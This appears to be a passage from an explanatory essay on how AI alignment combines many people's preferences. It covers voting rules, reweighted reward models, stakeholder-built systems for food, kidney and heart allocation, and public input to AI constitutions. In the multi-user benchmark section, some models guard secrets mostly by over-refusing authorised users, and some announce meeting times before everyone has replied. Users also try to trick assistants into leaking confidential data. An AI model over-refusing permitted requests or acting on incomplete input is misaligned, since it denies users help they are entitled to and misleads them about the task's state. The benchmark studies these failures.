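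The first model was trained on all the comparisons, weighted equally. A second used the same comparisons but weighted each rater by their chance of selection for a panel of 145. A third used only the 5,737 comparisons from one such panel. GPT-5.2 then used 75 principles that a representative group of about 1,000 Americans had helped write to rank the models' answers to 3,000 questions.

For the largest models, with 8 billion parameters, the reweighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The effect is small, and the researchers changed two things at once. The new weights adjust for demographics and also stop people who rated more responses from having more influence.

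The panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, but this larger gap is hard to attribute to representation. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, training on a panel has the same objective as reweighting. The extra gain must come from the particular panel or from how training works on a smaller dataset. Every model had the same number of updates, so the panel model went through its data about 20 times and the others twice. The panel model still came first when the researchers retrained it with fewer updates, but they drew only one panel, and only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.

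In a second test of aggregation, the researchers combined GPT-5.2's 15,000 rankings of the models using six methods, including Bradley-Terry, Borda and Copeland. All six put the panel model first and the reweighted model above the unweighted one. This agreement is unsurprising, because reasonable voting rules give similar results when voters largely agree, and the "voters" here were repeated judgements by one language model. Two of its rankings of the same answers typically agreed on about 89% of pairs.

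### How often voting rules can disagree

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option by majority vote. If there is one, Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries all choose it, so switching between these rules makes no difference. Borda, plurality and instant runoff may choose something else. In the earlier political example, X is the Condorcet winner, but Borda picks the compromise, Y.

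Real elections usually have a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) finds one in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. But only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free voting website had one. The polls with a winner averaged 33 voters and nine options, so they are more like a group of annotators judging a chatbot's responses than public elections are. Not all of the other 26% contain cycles, because ties can also prevent a Condorcet winner, especially in small polls.

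Counting cycles in preference data requires several people to judge the same responses. In PRISM, people rate responses within their own conversations, so researchers would have to predict how others would have rated each response. The number of cycles would then depend partly on the prediction model.

Random preferences produce more cycles as the number of options grows. With three people and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as responses are added, but not that this happens quickly. In one case, its upper bound on the chance of no cycle is (2303/2304)^(n/4) for n responses, which falls to a half at about 6,400 responses. Cycles may appear with far fewer responses, but real preferences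 are also far from random. A cycle among poor responses does no harm if another response beats them all.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds cycles much more often, in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. It treats performance measures as voters and language models as candidates. However, it counts a subject if any three of six measures produce a cycle among any three models, and the measures, which include accuracy, running time and output length, often conflict. The result is a good reason to be careful when combining benchmarks, but it isn't an estimate of how often groups of people have cyclic preferences.

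Even without cycles, rules can differ in how well they find common ground. Chooi and colleagues tested the voting rules on real data from PrefLib, a public library of preference datasets, as well as on simulated voters. The rules ranked in the same order on both, with Borda the best of the standard rules and plurality the worst. The score still favours veto rules, but plurality's poor result no longer depends on language models simulating the voters.

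The size of the difference varies a lot by topic. It was much smaller on trust in institutions than on abortion, with an average critical ε of 0.013 for plurality and 0.003 for Borda. This may be because abortion is more polarising, but the study's measure of polarisation is a poor test of that. The measure is how far people's average agreement with statements, on a scale from 0 to 10, is from 5. A topic on which half the people answered 0 and half answered 10 would therefore count as not polarising at all.

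### Negotiation or a vote

Recommendation systems are a natural place to compare aggregation rules because travellers, hotels and local residents, for example, may all want different things from the same list. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) propose giving each kind of stakeholder a language-model agent that ranks the options, then merging the rankings by vote. They suggest comparing Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs and versions of Kemeny's method, which finds the ranking closest overall to everyone's, but they haven't run the comparison yet.

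Uchoa and colleagues compared mediation by a language model with a numerical aggregation rule, using invented stakeholders in education. According to a review by Forster and colleagues, mediation could favour marginalised groups, while the numerical rule tended to maximise overall utility. But the study tested only one rule. A rule that maximised the lowest utility any stakeholder received would also favour badly served groups, so the result doesn't show that mediation is fairer than numerical aggregation in general. A language model may also recognise which invented stakeholders are meant to be disadvantaged, and give them more help than it would give real people who described their needs less clearly.

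Forster and colleagues also note that negotiation between agents can go wrong when the agents conform to one another, defer to whoever speaks first or give way to the most articulate. In a tourism recommender that combined negotiation with voting, Banerjee and colleagues found that the aggregation strategy strongly affected how often agents made things up and how stable the results were.

Chooi and colleagues' experiment compares a language model with voting rules more directly, because both used the same information. They gave GPT-5-mini 20 statements and 20 voters' rankings of them, and asked it to write a compromise. With voters from the general population, it did better than Borda on abortion (0.003 compared with 0.008) but worse on trust in institutions (0.010 compared with 0.003). The rankings helped it little with the all-conservative groups described earlier, where it still scored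 0.198 on abortion. The researchers suspect that training had adapted the model to the general population, which would not affect a voting rule.

### Which differences recur

The most consistent finding is that rules based on majorities or first choices serve people outside the largest group poorly. Plurality did badly on both simulated and real rankings, and in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments a single pooled reward served a small group worse than separate rewards did. The effect is largest when people disagree most. In the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, random dictatorship also lost the most total welfare where majorities were smallest.

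The evidence for any particular method of protecting the worst-off is much weaker. Training for the lowest-scoring group helped in MaxMin-RLHF, where the groups had conflicting tastes, but not in the federated experiment, where the countries' scores were already close. Many of these studies also used language models to simulate people. If a model exaggerates what people with the same background have in common, the groups will look more distinct than they are, and methods that treat groups separately will look more useful.

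### Assistants that are told which rule to follow

A good rule is of little use if the system doesn't follow it. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models explicit rules for serving several people at once.

In the first of three tasks, the assistant receives conflicting requests from colleagues and must give priority to those with more authority. For example, a chief executive wants to stop developing a product and an engineer wants to continue. In the second, it guards confidential information that only some users may see, while others try to trick it. In the third, it schedules a meeting, and everyone's availability counts equally. These are the scores, out of 100, for five of the models:

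| Model | Choosing which requests to follow | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

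The best models nearly always choose the right requests, but they carry out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 92.4% to 82.0%. Some models protect secrets largely by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored low on helping authorised users.

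Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score also fell as conversations went on, from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a model that follows a rule when tested once may not keep following it. Scheduling was the hardest task, partly because the assistant had to ask people for missing information. Some models announced a time before everyone had replied. GLM-5.3 succeeded 85.2% of the time when people gave their availability all at once, but only 75.0% when they revealed it gradually.

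The people and organisations in these tests were invented, and a language model played the users in the second and third tasks. Human raters found a sample of those cases realistic, but their ratings don't show how often such failures happen at work. The benchmark also doesn't test which rule is best. Yang and colleagues set the priorities themselves, and warn against treating seniority as a general guide to whose wishes should count. They argue that authority should come from an explicit policy that users can challenge, and that software outside the language model should check who is allowed to see confidential information.

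## Systems built from stakeholders' own judgments

Most of the experiments so far used simulated people or reused existing data. A few projects have instead asked real people what a system should do and built the answers into it. Each project had to choose how to combine the answers, usually at several points, and most tested only one method.

### Sharing out donated food

412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh charity whose data appeared in the discussion of welfare floors, takes calls from shops and caterers that have food about to expire. A dispatcher picks an organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. In 2018, a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to remember places they had used recently. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but favours wealthier areas, where donors are often located.

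For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working out this trade-off with three of the charity's staff, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting one couple as one) and six donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since their last donation. The researchers fitted a separate weighted sum of these features to each participant's answers. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose the model that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

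When a donation arrives, all 23 models rank the eligible organisations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Lee and colleagues chose Borda because it is simple and works well despite errors in the estimated preferences. Borda also favours compromises, and the twelve highest-scoring organisations often included no stakeholder group's first choice. Several participants asked to see those first choices as well.

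The participants set the voting weights, and all but one thought the weights should depend on people's roles. The average of their proposals gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Members of a group share its votes equally, so one employee has about five times the weight of one recipient organisation and eight times the weight of one donor. The weights affect the result because the staff's models gave more importance than the others to travel time and the date of the last donation. One volunteer, who had put poverty and access to food first, trusted the charity less after seeing the staff's priorities.

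Lee and colleagues then replayed 1,760 donations from March to August 2018:

| | Human dispatchers | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 = equal, 100 = one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

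Food went to more organisations and to poorer areas, without longer journeys. Choosing at random would have distributed the food more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas. The comparison does not show how much of the change came from the Borda count or the group weights, because any method that scored every organisation would have kept dispatchers from forgetting some. The replay also left out the human dispatcher, who makes the final choice in the real tool.

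Lee and colleagues thought it virtually impossible for participants to gain by lying, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. That seems too optimistic for the recipient organisations, which are both voters and candidates. A small food pantry knows it will be small in every decision, so it could gain over time by claiming that small organisations should come first, although its 3% of the votes would limit the gain.

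### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. A kidney exchange looks for groups of these patient-donor pairs who can swap donors. Its algorithm finds the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but when several sets tie, it needs a way to choose between them. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues surveyed members of the public in 2016 and 2017 about how to break these ties.

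First, 100 people listed patient characteristics that a policy should or should not consider. The researchers kept the three that people most often said should count: age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and other aspects of health. They acknowledge that people probably listed age more often because they had given it as an example. They dropped having dependents, although 18 people said it should count and only five said it should not.

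Another 289 people then compared every pair of eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The researchers pooled the answers and fitted one Bradley-Terry score to each patient. Every participant judged every pair, so the scores put the patients in the same order as the Borda count would. The 30-year-old who drank rarely and had no cancer won 94% of comparisons and scored 1. An otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission came second, scoring 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission came last, scoring 0.003.

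These scores predict how often people would choose one patient over another. A score of 1 against 0.24 means that people would pick the first patient about 81% of the time, not that saving that patient is four times as important. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the set of that size with the highest total score.

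In 20 simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores, but the scores changed which pairs did. With the scores, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of this difference came from pairs who were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB.

The researchers then replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The matches hardly changed. The lack of a common scale did little harm here because the number of transplants always came first. The researchers, not the public, chose this priority. They never asked whether saving one young patient could matter more than saving two old ones, and they thought it would be wrong to infer an answer from comparisons of single patients. They also advised against using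 their weights in a real exchange without input from patients, donors and doctors.

The respondents were judging what should happen to other people, not reporting their own interests. A welfare floor in Wojtowicz and colleagues' analysis of kidney preferences therefore protects a respondent from a policy they disapprove of, but it does not protect a patient from missing a transplant.

### Judging whole outcomes in heart transplantation

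Asking people to choose between two patients mixes up what they want a system to achieve with how it should achieve it. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to compare the results of whole policies. In one question, one policy gave 0.7 more years of life per donated heart than the other and led to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but gave 55 fewer transplants a year to patients from disadvantaged communities. People could choose either policy or answer that it was too close to call.

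The method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of six outcomes. Each answer rules out some possible weightings, and the algorithm chooses the next question to rule out many of those that remain. If 30 questions aren't enough, the algorithm switches to a large set of candidate weightings. The person compares a sample of them, and the algorithm uses the resulting order to eliminate others. The 26 people who finished answered about 40 questions on average, and another 22 gave up.

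Zilberstein and colleagues combined the answers by scaling each person's weights so that their squares added up to 1, then averaging across people. The resulting policy maximises the sum of the scaled utilities. As with the 0-to-1 rescaling of returns, the choice of scale affects people's influence. Someone who cares equally about all six outcomes gets a weight of 0.41 on each, or 2.45 in total, while someone who cares about only one gets 1. Scaling everyone's weights to add up to 1 instead would shift the average towards people with a single priority.

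The combined weights, rescaled to add up to 1, were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and between 0.04 and 0.12 for the other four outcomes. One of those four, the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match, had an average weight of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people cared about it a great deal and most cared very little. Averaging probably gives this minority's concern more weight than taking the median would.

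The researchers trained a policy to maximise the combined utility and tested it on American patient and donor data from April to December 2019. They compared it with the current US policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life.

| | Current policy | Most years gained | Stakeholders' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
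| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Average distance a heart travels | 610 miles | 745 miles | 731 miles |
| Combined utility, as a share of the best possible with hindsight | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The simple rule needs no survey and already reaches 92%, so most of the improvement over current policy doesn't depend on one. The stakeholders' weights mainly changed who received the hearts. With those weights, both disadvantaged groups got more transplants than under the simple rule, and the average gain per heart fell by only about a tenth of a year. Zilberstein and colleagues mention that fairer or strategyproof rules could replace the average, but they didn't test any, so the effect of the aggregation rule is unknown.

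### A constitution chosen by vote

No list of six outcomes can cover everything a general-purpose chatbot does. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public for written principles instead. The team, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

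The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and any that they thought a constitution could not put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. Polis then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. (The printed group sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than 1,002.)

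To choose among the statements, the researchers used group-aware consensus. For each statement s, this multiplies together the estimated share of each opinion group g that agrees:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), over all groups g.

The score runs from 0 to 1, and strong opposition from one group is enough to make it low. For example, a statement with support from everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group scores 0.70, while a statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The second statement ranks higher even though it has less support overall (86% of all participants, compared with about 89% for the first).

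The formula is Nash welfare with groups in place of people and agreement rates in place of returns. An agreement rate has a natural zero, so this version avoids the problem of arbitrary constants. But it gives every group the same power regardless of size, so the result depends on how the software divides people into groups. If the software had found a third group of only ten people, their opposition could also have excluded a statement. The formula does not protect people who disagree with everyone else but are spread evenly across the groups.

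The law article *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose apply to everyone. This is largely right, though the formula requires broad support in both groups, not just a majority overall.

Huang and colleagues also had to decide how many statements to include. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 too, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They matched the number to make training easier and to keep the two constitutions comparable, and they acknowledge that there was no correct cut-off. They also merged similar statements so that an idea would not count more because many people had suggested it. They could instead have kept every statement and used the more popular ones more often in training.

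Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, and the two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public model tended to reframe the matter positively where Anthropic's refused. These differences come from changing the whole constitution, so they don't show what group-aware consensus achieved compared with a simple majority. The study had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

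### Public advice to OpenAI

OpenAI consults the public but does not decide by vote. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes the Model Spec as the document that defines how the company wants its models to behave. By then, OpenAI had begun pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. OpenAI found that they largely agreed with the document, and it made some changes where they did not.

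According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The company therefore used judgement to combine the answers rather than a rule announced in advance.

Lee and colleagues distinguish between direct and mediated participation. In direct participation, people's answers go straight into the system, as the 23 models did at the food charity. In mediated participation, designers hear the answers and then decide what to do. They think the mediated form suits organisations that want to keep full control, while the direct form suits cases where trust and fair procedure matter most. A company that might receive dangerous or unworkable proposals has a good reason to keep a veto. But if it does, participants can't predict what effect their answers will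 have, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company rejected a proposal on principle or because it was inconvenient.

### Fixed orders of authority

Once a chatbot is in use, the major developers settle most conflicts by ranking the parties involved. The Model Spec has a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, then instructions from users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models ranks trust in Anthropic, its business customers and users in broadly the same order, but gives users some protections that a business cannot remove.

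Economists call the simplest version of such an order a serial dictatorship. The first person narrows the options, the second narrows what is left, and so on. Suppose Ben is the developer, Ana runs a business that uses the system, and Chloe is a user. Ben forbids C. If Ana insists on A, Chloe gets nothing. If Ana leaves the choice open, Chloe picks B and gets 3. She can't get C however much it is worth to her, so doubling her returns would not change the outcome. Unlike aggregation, a fixed order does not weigh her loss against the others' gains.

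This is also the order's main practical advantage. It needs no common scale, never produces a majority cycle, and gives Chloe no reason to exaggerate. Businesses can predict how their products will behave, and users can't override a safety rule just by wanting something badly enough. Anthropic justifies its place at the top by saying it is ultimately responsible for the model. People can still try to cheat by claiming more authority than they have.

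The case for aggregation is that responsibility for a system doesn't make someone's interests more important. When stakeholders are ranked by responsibility, millions of users rank below one company, and people who are affected but give no instructions have no rank, so their protection depends on the rules the developer writes. The ranking also can't settle a conflict between two users of equal rank, such as colleagues who share an assistant and want different meeting times.

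Developers can combine the two approaches by using public input to write the highest-priority rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms that help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. But the public has influence only to the extent that the company lets public input change the rules.

### How far to trust the answers

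The moral preferences people state can depend on how they are asked. At the food charity, one staff member prioritised poverty and income when she wrote explicit rules. When she compared pairs of organisations, she thought of real deliveries and prioritised travel time. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons, but a designer who had used only one method would have recorded only one of these views. People can also have good reasons for changing their minds. A volunteer who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones realised, while writing rules, that size should not matter.

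The learned models also predicted new answers imperfectly. For 14 participants in the food project, accuracy on 50 new comparisons ranged from 56% to 94%. In the heart study, it averaged 76%, rising to 91% when near-ties counted as correct. Some errors may come from inconsistent answers and some from assuming that people add up weighted features. Asking some questions twice would help separate the two. A more flexible model did not help in the heart study. For the 13 participants who had explained their choices in writing, language models given those explanations predicted at most 79% of new answers, compared with 82% for the weighted sum.

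The samples are a more serious weakness. All but one of the people in the food project were white, and none was a client of the organisations that received the food. The heart study recruited from academic communities, and 14 of its 26 participants had doctorates. Huang and colleagues had a much better sample, but they couldn't balance it by race, and they excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. They also surveyed only Americans, although people in many other countries use chatbots. Reweighting can correct for groups that are underrepresented in a sample, but not for groups that are missing from it.

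Even a perfect sample would leave the designers with a lot of power, because they choose the questions, the options and the aggregation rule. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues, using the example of school-assignment algorithms, that collecting individual preferences can hold back progress towards distributive justice. For instance, a family can rank the schools on offer but cannot use the ranking to ask for better ones. The paper recommends treating preferences as one useful signal within broader forms of democratic participation.

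The food charity shared this power most, since its stakeholders helped set their own voting weights. They also approved of the Borda count, but three of them said they struggled to think of an alternative. Showing participants the results that several voting rules would produce from their own answers would give them a real choice. Outsiders can already make a similar comparison for the public constitution, because Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code they used to select its principles.
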